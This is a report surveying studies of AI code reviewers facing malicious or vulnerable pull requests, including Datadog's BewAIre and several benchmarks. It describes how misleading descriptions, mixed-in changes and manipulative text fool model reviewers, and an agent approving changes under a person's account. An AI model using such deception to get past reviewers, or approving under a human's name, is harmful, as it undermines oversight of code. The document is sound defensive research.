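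Each reviewer could read the diff, search the project and look at earlier reviews. The researchers collapsed the project's history so that the original fix wouldn't reveal the answer. They instructed the model to review the pull request and approve or decline it, without mentioning security, so any security concern had to come from the model. Commercial reviewers such as Copilot look for security flaws by default, so the same models might do better inside those products.

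Melo and colleagues measured the share of harmful pull requests that each reviewer rejected, and the share it rejected for the right security reason, as judged by another model that read the reviewer's explanation. The second measure matters because a reviewer might reject a dangerous change over its style or a lack of tests, and the contributor could then fix that problem and resubmit the change with the vulnerability intact.

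### A set chosen to be hard

The researchers scored the reviewers on only 1,062 of the 2,250 pull requests. They had first run two weaker, inexpensive reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and discarded the 1,188 cases (53%) that both rejected. The published rejection rates are therefore lower than they would have been on the full set, and they don't estimate how many such attacks would get past a reviewer in practice.

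Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano are also among the eight reviewers in the results, which puts them at a disadvantage. The filter kept only cases that at least one of them had approved, so their rejection rates on those cases in the filtering run can't have averaged more than 50%. This limit didn't apply to the other six reviewers, but three of them (DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast) also did much worse than the leaders, so the filter doesn't explain the whole gap between strong and weak models.

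Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected more of the harmful changes than the other five models in every class of weakness, by about 20 percentage points on average. They rejected roughly 70% or more of these changes under every style of description.

### Results by class of weakness

The 1,062 cases cover ten common classes of weakness. The reviewers explained some of them far better than others:

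| Weakness | What goes wrong | Rejected for the right security reason |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection and code injection | The program runs an outsider's input as a command | Above 80% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Out-of-bounds read | The program reads past the end of a block of memory | Below 50% for every reviewer except GPT-5.5 |
| Use-after-free | The program uses memory it has already released | 30% for Claude Opus 4.7, 20% for GPT-5.5 |

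The filtering results are consistent with this. The filter kept only 65 SQL injection cases, the fewest of any class, and 148 out-of-bounds read cases, the most.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Reviewers often found memory errors but described them as ordinary bugs. One typical explanation was that "removing the bounds check introduces out-of-bounds reads". This is accurate, but it leaves out how an attacker could use the error, so the scoring didn't count it as a security reason.

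These reviews contain good judgements of how the code functions but never address the author's intent. The missing credit matters little for the code itself, because the reviewer has found the right line and the fix is to restore the check. It matters more for how the team responds to the author, since a review comment is enough if a developer removed a bounds check by mistake, but a deliberate removal needs investigating.

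### The same code with a different explanation

Melo and colleagues paired the same code with different descriptions, which let them separate how well reviewers spot a vulnerability from how readily they accept the author's claims. Reviewers often caught claims that the diff contradicted. For example, even GPT-5.4-nano frequently objected when a description mentioned new tests and the change contained none. The most effective justifications were ones the reviewer could not check. With two of these styles, the weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35% of the changes.

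GLM-5 could recognise dangerous code and still approve it. Of the changes it approved when they were described in the style that fooled it most, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. It rejected one change for "removing critical security features under false pretenses", then approved identical code because it "correctly implements the cleanup", mistakenly treating the author's explanation as evidence.

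The models were also vulnerable to different styles of description. One style cut Grok Code Fast's rejection rate to 10%, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned at greater length in response to the same style and rejected 80% of the changes. A team can't assume that a description that fails to mislead one model will also fail to mislead another.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several related experiments. In one, Shahriar and colleagues added hints to vulnerable and safe functions, such as a note that an automated analysis had marked the code safe. All eight models they tested were susceptible. The hints mainly changed how willing the models were to flag code, and had less effect on how well they could tell vulnerable from safe code. In Böke and Torka's study, obfuscation similarly made models more suspicious of both harmless and vulnerable functions.

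Other results are less worrying. *Trusting the Tool* reports that Thornton found no significant effect of misleading code comments on frontier models, although a test with 100 samples could easily miss a modest effect. In another experiment, ALIBI, separating the code from comments the model couldn't verify was a better defence than telling the model to distrust them.

A reviewer can't ignore the description altogether, because judging intent means comparing the code with its stated purpose. As a compromise, the model could first write down what the diff does without seeing the description, then read the description and compare the two. Melo and colleagues similarly suggest that the reviewer list the author's claims and test each one against the code or independent evidence.

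### Who names bad intent

Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly identified the pull-request author's deception in about a quarter of its review transcripts, with phrases such as "fabricated justification" and "clear attempt to reintroduce a vulnerability". GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok Code Fast each did so in under 1% of theirs, and the remaining models in under 10%.

GPT-5.5 was nevertheless one of the two most robust reviewers. It investigated more than most, used its tools heavily, and rejected many changes because the description didn't match the code. Those rejections didn't require a judgement about whether the author was dishonest or mistaken, so a reviewer can protect the code quite well while almost never commenting on intent.

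The prompt didn't ask about intent, so these figures measure what the models volunteered. GPT-5.5 might have recognised many more of the attacks if the researchers had asked it directly. Claude Opus 4.7's higher figure doesn't prove that it is better at recognising malice, because the set contains no harmless pull requests. Honest developers sometimes undo a security fix by accident, or because it broke something else. If Opus accused them just as often, its accusations wouldn't help distinguish attackers from honest developers.

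### Attacks that pass the tests

Wang and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use, running three review tools with their normal instructions and two models in each. Their 208 attacks all meet the conditions for working malicious code described earlier. The attacks target ten real projects, nearly all written in Python, and cover risks such as bypassed logins, exposed data and theft. In a project that sells event tickets, for example, the researchers planted a flaw in the code that handles gift cards. The tests still pass, so a reviewer that checks only whether the software works would find nothing wrong.

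When the whole attack arrived in a single pull request, the tools detected between 42% and 79% of the attacks:

| Review tool | Model | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Copilot | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
| Copilot | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |

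An attack counted as detected only if the review identified what the planted code made possible. Another model judged this without being told which tool had written the review. Unrelated complaints did not count, so these figures are closer to the share of changes rejected for the right security reason than to an overall rejection rate.

The choice of review software affected detection about as much as the choice of model. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the attacks when run in OpenCodeReview and 67% when run in Claude Code. Replacing Haiku with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code raised detection by another 12 percentage points. Claude Code had written the attacks, which might have made them easier or harder for it to recognise.

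Splitting an attack across several pull requests changed detection by at most five percentage points, but mixing its parts with genuine changes lowered detection by 10 to 18 points.

### The browser cookie

One of the missed attacks involved a feature that lets users mark a browser as trusted. The site stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser so it can recognise that browser later. The cookie was tied to a scrambled form of the user's password, so it stopped working if the user changed the password. It also expired after a set time.

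The attack removed the cookie's link to the password and loosened its time limit. Someone who had stolen the cookie could then keep using it after the victim changed the password, and for longer than the site intended. Most people would change their password if they thought someone had broken into their account, so the attack disabled a protection that victims were likely to rely on.

The reviewer described both edits correctly. It then called them deliberate tradeoffs between security and ease of use, and reported no problem.

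This is probably the clearest published example of the gap between judging what code does and judging its intent in a code review. The reviewer found the relevant lines and correctly identified what each edit did, so reading the code better wouldn't have helped much. But it missed what the two edits allowed together, and it attributed them to an innocent motive that nobody had confirmed.

The innocent motive was plausible, since developers do loosen login rules when users complain about them, and the code would look the same either way. Without settling the motive, the reviewer could have reported that a stolen cookie would now keep working after a password change and asked whether the team wanted that. An honest developer could answer in a minute, and the team would learn about the risk even if the answer were a lie. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the misses were of this kind,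 so the case shows only that such a miss can happen.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, where the reviewer blocks a harmful change but names the wrong problem. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard. PRGuard first proposes a specific vulnerability and then looks for evidence in the repository that it is real. Both systems reviewed 31 pull requests, each of which introduced a known vulnerability or failed to fix one completely.

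CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 changes but named the actual flaw in only 16. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek v4-pro, blocked 22 and also named the flaw in 22. One change let users resume a saved session by supplying its identifier, without checking that the session belonged to their project. CodeRabbit blocked it because of an unrelated problem with how a page displayed a secret. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left everyone's saved sessions exposed.

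The comparison is less favourable to PRGuard than it looks, because PRGuard itself had found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities using a different model.

| | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cases discovered by PRGuard | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 19 other cases | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On the other 19 cases, the two systems named the flaw equally often, and CodeRabbit blocked only two of them for the wrong reason. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, but weak evidence about how often this happens or whether PRGuard would prevent it.

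CodeRabbit did worst when the evidence lay outside the files that the change touched. It named none of those seven flaws, compared with 16 of the other 24. Missing checks are especially hard to see in a diff because there is no suspicious line to find. When Chen and colleagues gave models only the diff for 12 cases of missing checks, GPT-5.5 blocked one, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With PRGuard's full procedure, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five.

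Access to the whole repository isn't always enough to identify a flaw, though. The researchers also let a Codex agent search freely for three flaws that could be spotted only by comparing the code with a similar but unconnected part of the project. Over six runs, the agent blocked the change four times but never named the flaw. Three flaws are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result fits the earlier evidence that a reviewer needs a specific question before it searches.

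The verdict of a single review is also partly random. When PRGuard reviewed the same 44 harmful pull requests twice, its verdict changed in up to 25% of cases. Melo et al. and Wang et al. ran each review only once. Their overall percentages are probably fairly stable, but an attacker whose change is rejected might get it approved by submitting it again.

### Accidental flaws in real projects

Reversed fixes and planted attacks may not resemble the flaws that developers introduce by accident. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore traced 265 vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, back to the changes that introduced them. They gave each change to eight models, along with its original message and the repository, but removed the history that would have revealed the fix. Their benchmark,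 SecPRBench, counts a flaw as found only if the review explains its cause.

| Model | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences between the top four models are too small to be statistically clear. All eight models together missed 23 of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but a second judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings.

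These models are newer than most of those in the other simulations, and newer models can be much better reviewers. With the same software and settings, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found. The results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier experiments may therefore understate what current models can do.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. One nine-line change to curl, a common tool for transferring data, left the program pointing at memory it would later release. All eight models reported something in the right file, but four said the program would fail to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT models called it a logic error. A developer who followed such advice might make the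 flaw worse.

On average, the models in this test found nearly three-quarters of the memory errors and about half of the logic errors. In SEVRA-BENCH, however, memory errors were the hardest to explain. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues were testing security review and gave credit for correctly describing the fault, while Melo and colleagues never mentioned security and required the reviewer to recognise the danger. These results suggest that models are good at recognising memory errors but don't always treat them as security problems unless asked.

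Dedicated security tools had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model did in OpenAI's general coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent found 7.7 points more on the cases it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. Reviews can also list a correct finding below other items. For each of the top four models, the first item described the target flaw in only about half of the reviews.

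The developers in this study presumably meant no harm, so the study can't measure how well models judge intent. But a reviewer that misses a quarter of these flaws when the message is honest would probably miss at least as many if someone had written them on purpose and described them misleadingly.

### Malicious code met during another job

Models also read unfamiliar code during tasks that don't ask for a review. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice malicious code during such tasks. They hid malicious code in eight popular projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to package each project as a tool for other AI agents to use.

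The models rarely objected. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one of 371 samples (0.27%), and the best model, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 (7.28%). The scoring was also generous, because the judge was told to credit any security precaution in the finished tool, even if the model hadn't noticed the malicious code.

These figures may understate how well the models could recognise the malicious code, because the prompt told them to "mainly read the readme file instead of the code". A model that followed this instruction might barely have looked at the malicious part. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to assess whether the project was safe and refuse if it wasn't, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%, so both models could apparently detect far more than their original refusal rates suggested.

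The improvement may be smaller than it seems, because the test included no clean projects. A model told to refuse unsafe code might also refuse a lot of safe code, as models did with obfuscated functions. All six models are now old, and packaging a project is quite different from reviewing a diff. Still, the test gives reason not to assume that a coding agent has checked a project just because it has read and used it.

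### Few harmless changes and no human reviewers

Only one of these studies measured how often reviewers wrongly block a safe pull request:

| Study | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | 1,062 | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 208 | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 89 | 50 | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 265 | 265 repaired versions, not scored for false alarms | None |
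| Shao and colleagues | 371 | None | None |

The 50 harmless cases are versions of the harmful ones with the complete fix in place. PRGuard blocked five of them with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek, for false positive rates of 10% and 8%. With so few cases, the true rates could be from about 2% to 22%. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six it reviewed, but six cases are too few to estimate its rate reliably.

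At those rates, a team that submits 200 changes a week would see 16 to 20 false alarms, which would be hard to tolerate. Ordinary changes might cause fewer, because the repaired versions all contain security-sensitive code, which invites suspicion. Most of the shop's pull requests would deal with things like icons and page layouts.

The repaired versions in SecPRBench give a rough idea of how much the models report besides the known flaw. Seven of the eight models made between 4% and 31% fewer findings per review once the flaw was gone, and MiniMax M3 made 11% more, so the models still reported many findings in the repaired code. Some of those may be real problems, and Yang and colleagues say that their results don't measure false alarms.

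None of the studies gave the same pull requests to people, so they can't show whether a model reviewer is better or worse than a human one. SecPRBench's 265 changes don't provide that comparison either. Any human review of them evidently failed to stop them, but the researchers could collect only flaws that had been merged. The set therefore excludes any flaw that a human reviewer caught in time, and people would score close to zero on it however good they were.

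Research on people suggests that they too find more flaws when told what to look for. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing vulnerabilities. Instructions to focus on security helped them find the flaws, but adding a security checklist did not help further, even when it was tailored to the code change. A short instruction also produced most of the improvement in the models that Shao and colleagues tested.

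Human review may also be getting less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public repositories from AI developers and found that human reviewers generally left fewer comments per thousand lines of code where there were more signs of AI automation. Some of the code may have needed fewer corrections, so fewer comments don't prove that people read it less carefully. But if they did, a model's mistaken approval is more likely to be the final decision.

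## How a reviewer built to look for malice performs in operation

The reviewers in those simulations had to judge whether a change was fit to merge, and few had instructions to consider whether its author meant harm. Datadog's reviewer, BewAIre, looks only for malicious intent. It checks the nearly 10,000 pull requests that the company's public and private repositories receive each week.

### From pull request to alert

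Lamb and colleagues describe the first version of the system, which collects each change from GitHub and has a model judge the diff together with details of its author and repository. If the model judges the change malicious, the system alerts Datadog's security engineers, who investigate.

The added context helps because the same edit can be routine or alarming. A change to a build script's permissions is ordinary work for the team that maintains the script, but it is odd coming from a stranger's week-old account.

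BewAIre alerts the security team, and Datadog does not describe it as approving or blocking changes, so its speed matters. Lamb and colleagues write in one place that it starts with changes already merged, and in another that it scans every pull request opened. By February 2026 it was checking pull requests when they were opened. Even that can be too late. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes an attack in which the project's automated build tried to run the attacker's command 17 seconds after the pull request opened, and the alert came at 33 seconds.

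The model's verdicts got worse as the input grew, so BewAIre splits a large diff into chunks, preferably between files, otherwise at the end of a line. The model judges each chunk separately, and the pull request gets the most severe verdict, so one chunk judged malicious is enough to classify the whole pull request as malicious.

This rule stops a large harmless change from hiding a small payload, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each chunk had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, a diff of seven chunks would have a chance of nearly 7%. Splitting can also separate code that is suspicious only in combination, such as code that collects data and code that sends it elsewhere. A model that sees the two in different chunks may judge each harmless.

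### From a thousand false alarms a week to three

Early prototypes of BewAIre flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Over the next six months, Lamb and colleagues brought this down to a reported 0.03%. The table shows what the two rates mean for 10,000 pull requests a week, if one of them is malicious and the reviewer catches it:

| False positive rate | False alarms a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|
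| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 25% |

If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer that raises a thousand a week would keep four people busy full time, and it would be useless however many attacks it caught. A security team could easily handle a reviewer that raises three a week, because checking them would take half an hour.

Most of the improvement came from correcting the system's mistakes over time. The engineers described known false alarms in the prompt and told the system to ignore certain patterns they considered safe. They added hundreds of labelled pull requests to their test collection. For several months they also ran BewAIre in "shadow mode" on real changes, while security staff sorted every alert into true or false, and they used the results to adjust the prompt. Colleagues whose job is to simulate attacks tried to fool it. Lamb and colleagues found that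 newer models helped less than better prompts and data did, and were mainly of interest for cutting costs.

### Working back to recall

Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5% on a test set of "hundreds of PRs". They don't publish recall on that set, but a reader can estimate it. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless changes correctly passed. If the 0.03% false positive rate came from the same test, that share would be 99.97%, and so:

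```
recall = 2 × 93.5% − 99.97% = about 87%
```

The 0.03% false alarm rate probably comes from the months of live running, where three false alarms a week would produce it. It can't have come from that test, because one false alarm among 999 harmless changes is a rate of 0.1%. A rate of 0.03% requires at least about 3,300 harmless changes.

The estimate of recall holds despite this problem, because the plain accuracy figure leads to nearly the same answer. Accuracy of 99.3% allows very few false alarms, so missed attacks must account for most of the shortfall in balanced accuracy. If harmless changes were the large majority, as Lamb and colleagues indicate, the two figures together imply that recall was between 87% and 88% and that no more than about 5% of the test set was malicious. For instance, a reviewer that missed 5 of 39 malicious changes and raised no false alarms on 681 harmless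 ones would have an accuracy of 99.3% and a balanced accuracy of 93.6%.

Datadog gives both figures as minimums, so true recall on the set may be a little higher. The small number of attacks creates more uncertainty. With 5 misses in 39, the underlying recall could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

Lamb and colleagues also report that BewAIre caught every malicious commit linked to known npm compromises in another Datadog collection, but they don't say how many such commits there were. This is compatible with the result on the main test set, because that set also contained simulated attacks that people and language models had written to be hard to detect.

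Datadog built that test set, used it to tune the reviewer, and sells the reviewer, which it has offered in preview to customers of its code-scanning product. Its engineers add new false alarms to the set every month and improve the prompt in response, and they don't mention holding back a separate set for a final score. A reviewer tuned on its own test will usually score better on that test than on new code. The false positive rate is more believable than the accuracy figures, because Datadog's own staff had to deal with the alerts, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked either.

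### A second model that investigates

*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a later version with two stages. A cheap model first reads every diff and labels it suspicious or benign. The review ends there unless the diff is labelled suspicious, in which case a stronger model with tools examines the change. This model can read other files, list earlier commits, check dependencies against databases of known problems and look into the author's history. It can also find suspicious commits that somebody reversed to keep them out of the final diff.

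On 690 test diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%, reducing errors from 18 to one and false alarms from 17 to 0. The remaining error must therefore be a malicious change that the system passed. It was presumably the first stage's one error besides the 17 false alarms, because the second stage doesn't review changes that the first has cleared.

For both rates, the stages multiply:

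```
recall              = filter's recall × investigator's recall on what it receives
false positive rate = filter's rate × investigator's rate on what it receives
```

Suppose the filter flags 98% of malicious changes and 2.5% of harmless ones, and the investigator then confirms 98% of the malicious changes and 1% of the harmless ones it receives. Together they would have a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 0.025%, a hundredth of the filter's. A second check like this is very good at removing false alarms, but it can only lower recall. The filter therefore has to err towards flagging changes, and Doutre and colleagues deliberately made theirs "extra wary". This probably explains why its false positive rate of about 2.5% (17 harmless diffs) looks so much worse than the 0.03% reported for the earlier version.

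With no false alarms in fewer than 690 harmless diffs, the true false-alarm rate could still be over 0.4%, at 95% confidence, which would mean more than 40 false alarms a week at Datadog. The single miss isn't enough to calculate recall, because Doutre and colleagues don't say how many of the diffs were malicious. If 35 were, recall would be 97%, and if 7 were, it would be 86%.

Datadog's engineers describe one type of miss. Without tools, the filter accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, apparently treating them as legitimate company sites. The engineers fixed this with an ordinary program that compares every address in a change with a list of likely imitations and passes the result to the model. For whole packages, they report a detection rate of 95.5% on confirmed malware. The investigator receives a map of each package's files and opens only the parts it selects. For a package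 of median size, Datadog estimates that the filter costs 1.6 cents and an investigation about 17 cents. It assumes that only 5% of packages need investigating, which brings the average to 2.5 cents.

The code BewAIre has flagged includes penetration tests, in which people attack a company with its permission. This code can be the same as a real attacker's, so flagging it is correct even though its author means no harm. The security team can then ask whoever ordered the test whether the code is part of it.

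### What the safe patterns might cost

False alarms fell partly because BewAIre was told to ignore certain patterns. Lamb and colleagues give two examples: demonstration environments and tests of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Both exclusions are sensible. A TLS test, for example, may well contain dummy certificates and keys, which look like leaked secrets.

However, an exclusion removes true alarms along with false ones. If 5% of malicious changes fell within the excluded patterns, a reviewer that caught 87% of the others would catch about 83% overall. The test set would reveal this loss only if it included attacks that fit those patterns. An engineer who tunes the system by watching its alerts will tend to notice the drop in false alarms right away, but not the missed attacks.

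The risk depends on how narrow the rules are. Ignoring one known dummy certificate adds almost no risk, but ignoring everything that resembles a test would be risky because automated builds run test code, sometimes on machines that hold real credentials. GitHub took a similar risk when it stopped its password detector from scanning files with "test" in their path. Datadog doesn't publish its rules, which is reasonable because a list would help attackers most. Datadog could limit the damage by recording what the rules suppress and having someone check a sample.

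### Figures from other operators

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for other companies, does keep such a record in a comparable system. Cloudflare (2026) describes a detector for malicious JavaScript on its customers' websites. A specialised neural network examines the structure of each script, and a language model then reviews the scripts it flags. The company stores every flagged script so that it can audit the cases where the language model overruled the neural network.

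The second opinion cut false positives from about 0.3% of all traffic to about 0.1%, a threefold reduction. Counting each distinct script once, the rate fell about two-hundredfold, from about 1.39% to 0.007%. A likely reason for the difference is that a few very common scripts still cause false alarms every time a page loads them. At 3.5 billion scripts a day, a rate of 0.1% means about 3.5 million false alarms daily.

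An earlier Cloudflare post on its script detector is unusual in giving both precision (98%) and recall (90%). From these figures, Cloudflare predicted about two false positives a second at 40,000 scripts a second. The false-positive rate of 0.3% in the 2026 post, before the language model's check, would mean about 120 a second. The two posts may describe different versions of the detector, but one would expect such a gap when a company measures precision on a test set rich in malware and then applies that figure to traffic containing very little. The 2026 post gives no recall for the two stages together.

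Cloudflare also has a general code reviewer, which reviewed 48,095 merge requests (another name for pull requests) in a month, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Up to seven specialised agents read each change, and a coordinator removes duplicates and doubtful findings. The security agent reported 484 critical problems. Its instructions cover exploitable flaws and hard-coded secrets but don't mention malicious authors. The system is designed to favour approval, and it discards minified files before any agent reads them.

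Developers can overrule this reviewer by commenting "break glass", and did so 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. This isn't a false positive rate, because developers may overrule a correct objection when they're in a hurry, or make a pointless edit to satisfy a wrong one. The 0.6% is also a share of all merge requests, including those the reviewer didn't object to.

Other operators mostly publish measures of usefulness. GitHub reports that Copilot comments on 71% of the pull requests it reviews. GitHub also tracks whether developers like the comments and resolve the issues before merging. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, ran its reviewer in more than 1,900 of its own repositories for a year. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.70% of the reviewer's comments led to a code change in a later commit, compared with 44.45%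 of comments by people. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the precision of the comments peaked at 75.0%, according to *BitsAI-CR* (2025).

These figures measure ordinary review, not the detection of malice, and even as measures of ordinary review they should be read with caution. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that resolution rates record whether a suggested edit was applied or a discussion was closed, not whether the fault was repaired.

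Optimising for such measures might make a reviewer worse at questioning intent. Atlassian trained a filter to keep the comments most likely to lead to a code change, and it removes vague ones such as "Is this the best way?" A question like "why does this file need to run encoded code?" may get an answer but no code change, so such a filter could learn to remove it too. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues don't test for this.

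### Whether people still need to read the code

Atlassian leaves the final decision to people, and Cloudflare writes that its reviewer "isn't a replacement for human code review", at least with the models available in April 2026. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that coding agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes.

Monperrus starts from four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its own code. Monperrus holds that agents can now serve all four more cheaply and quickly. On this view, the worst arrangement is to have agents write code and people review it. The code arrives faster than anyone can read it, it looks plausible, and people approve it because the tests pass. Review then delays the work without providing real assurance.

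Good evidence supports the complaint about human review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. One developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) had gone from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to committing between 10,000 and 20,000.

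The evidence that agents are ready to take over is weaker. Monperrus presents no new data and relies heavily on a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs. Noticing an unreported bug is a different skill, and doubting an author's purpose is even further removed. The four purposes don't include checking whether a contributor is honest.

Monperrus acknowledges several weaknesses. A model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up. A model that reviews code from its own family may share the blind spots that produced the flaw. An attacker can also put text in a change that manipulates the reviewing model, a problem Monperrus says has no full solution. Monperrus would therefore leave high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code to human reviewers.

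The proposed remedy for missed defects is to have several independent agents review each change and require all of them to approve it. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that this would help less than hoped. If their eight models had missed flaws independently, all eight would have missed the same flaw about once in 5,000 cases. They did so in 23 of 265, or about one in 12. Some flaws are hard for every current model to find, and adding reviewers doesn't make them easier to find. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms, since any one reviewer can hold up a change.

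Reserving human reviewers for high-risk changes also requires identifying those changes. A malicious author would want the change to look routine, so the sorting step has to resist deception too. Datadog's BewAIre partly avoids this problem by screening every pull request, however routine it looks. The company presents it as a way to direct human reviewers to where their judgement matters most.

### What an approval is evidence of

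Both sides of this dispute can overestimate what an approval means. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji leads a team of three engineers. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change. Excluding automated dependency updates, all 263 merges into the main code over two weeks in October 2026 satisfied this rule. In 71 of them (27%), a coding agent had submitted the only approval through Manji's account.

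GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. Some passed on Manji's decision, and others rested entirely on the agent's assessment. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart. One small company's experience is weak evidence of how common this is, but any team whose agents use their owners' accounts could have the same problem. Copilot's approvals are easier to interpret because they appear under Copilot's own name.

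Even when it is clear that a model approved a change, the approval covers only what the model was asked to check. The reviewers that Melo and colleagues tested approved many harmful changes under a prompt that never mentioned security. A team therefore needs a separate record of whether a change was checked for malice, stating who or what did the check and on which version of the code.

Manji also asked the company's other two engineers when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the diff.

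## What happened when real malicious changes met model reviewers

Datadog has published BewAIre's verdicts on three real attacks, and the chief executive of Todoist, a to-do list app, has described how the company's own reviewer missed a fourth. BewAIre reviewed two of the three only after they had become public, so those verdicts are weaker evidence of how it would perform during an attack.

### The script in tj-actions

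In March 2025, an attacker obtained an access token for the automated account that helps maintain tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects run in their automated builds. According to Lamb and colleagues, the attacker used the token to add a malicious commit made to look like the work of Renovate, a program that updates dependencies. Developers see such updates often and may not read each one closely. The new code printed secrets from build machines' memory in the build logs, using Base64 to disguise both the secrets and the link to the malicious script.

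The attacker also moved all the component's version labels to the malicious commit. Any project that requested the component by version label then ran the new code without any change to its own code. The malicious change would not have appeared in the pull requests a model reviewed for that project, so only a reviewer of the component itself could have caught it.

Lamb and colleagues gave BewAIre a commit from the attack with its usual instructions to look for malice, and it classified the commit as malicious. Its explanation described an encoded Python script that found the program running the build, read that program's memory and extracted the values marked as secrets. It also flagged the encoding itself, a misleading commit message, and the lack of a digital signature, which would have helped show who made the commit.

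If BewAIre relied only on the diff, it detected the disguised code, decoded it correctly and identified the hidden script's purpose. But the verdict doesn't quite fit Lamb and colleagues' own description of the attack, in which the encoding hid a link to the script. A link alone doesn't show what the script does. The commit may come from a related attack that contained the whole script, or the model may have drawn on published reports of the attack.

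### The token theft in Nx

In the Nx attack of August 2025, a commit added unencoded lines to a file used in publishing the project's packages. The lines read the publishing token and sent it to an address on webhook.site, a public service that records whatever it receives. Anyone with the token could then have published malicious packages under Nx's name.

Given the same task as before, BewAIre described the commit as a "classic example of a supply chain attack", meaning one that reaches its victims through software they depend on. It pointed out that the address had nothing to do with Nx and that the code deliberately made the publishing job fail after taking the token. It also noted that the commit message included an instruction to skip the project's automated checks. Developers sometimes skip checks for harmless reasons, such as a small edit to the documentation, but skipping them is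 much harder to explain for a change to the publishing process.

A secret scanner would probably have found nothing here, because the code read the token from the machine's settings while running. BewAIre had to recognise what the code did with the token.

### Judging an attack that is already public

Both verdicts almost certainly came after the attacks were public. Neither project belongs to Datadog, and Lamb and colleagues describe the two attacks as known exploits that they continuously test BewAIre against. The Nx verdict also lists as a warning sign that the commit's author was "not found in GitHub currently", which suggests the account had already disappeared. A reviewer at the time of the attack might not have had that clue.

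This timing weakens the evidence in other ways too. Datadog's engineers used real attacks to tune BewAIre, so if it had missed a famous one, they would presumably have changed the prompt until BewAIre caught it. The underlying model's training data may also have included accounts of the attacks. Lamb and colleagues don't name the model, so readers can't check whether its training data ends before the attacks.

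Familiarity may not fully explain the verdicts, since Zhao and colleagues' detector still found over 90% of malicious packages published too late for its models to have seen. BewAIre also cited specific lines in the Nx commit and correctly described their effect. The two verdicts are therefore reasonable evidence that a model asked about malice can explain this kind of theft, but weak evidence that BewAIre would have caught either attack before anyone knew about it.

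### A command hidden in a file name

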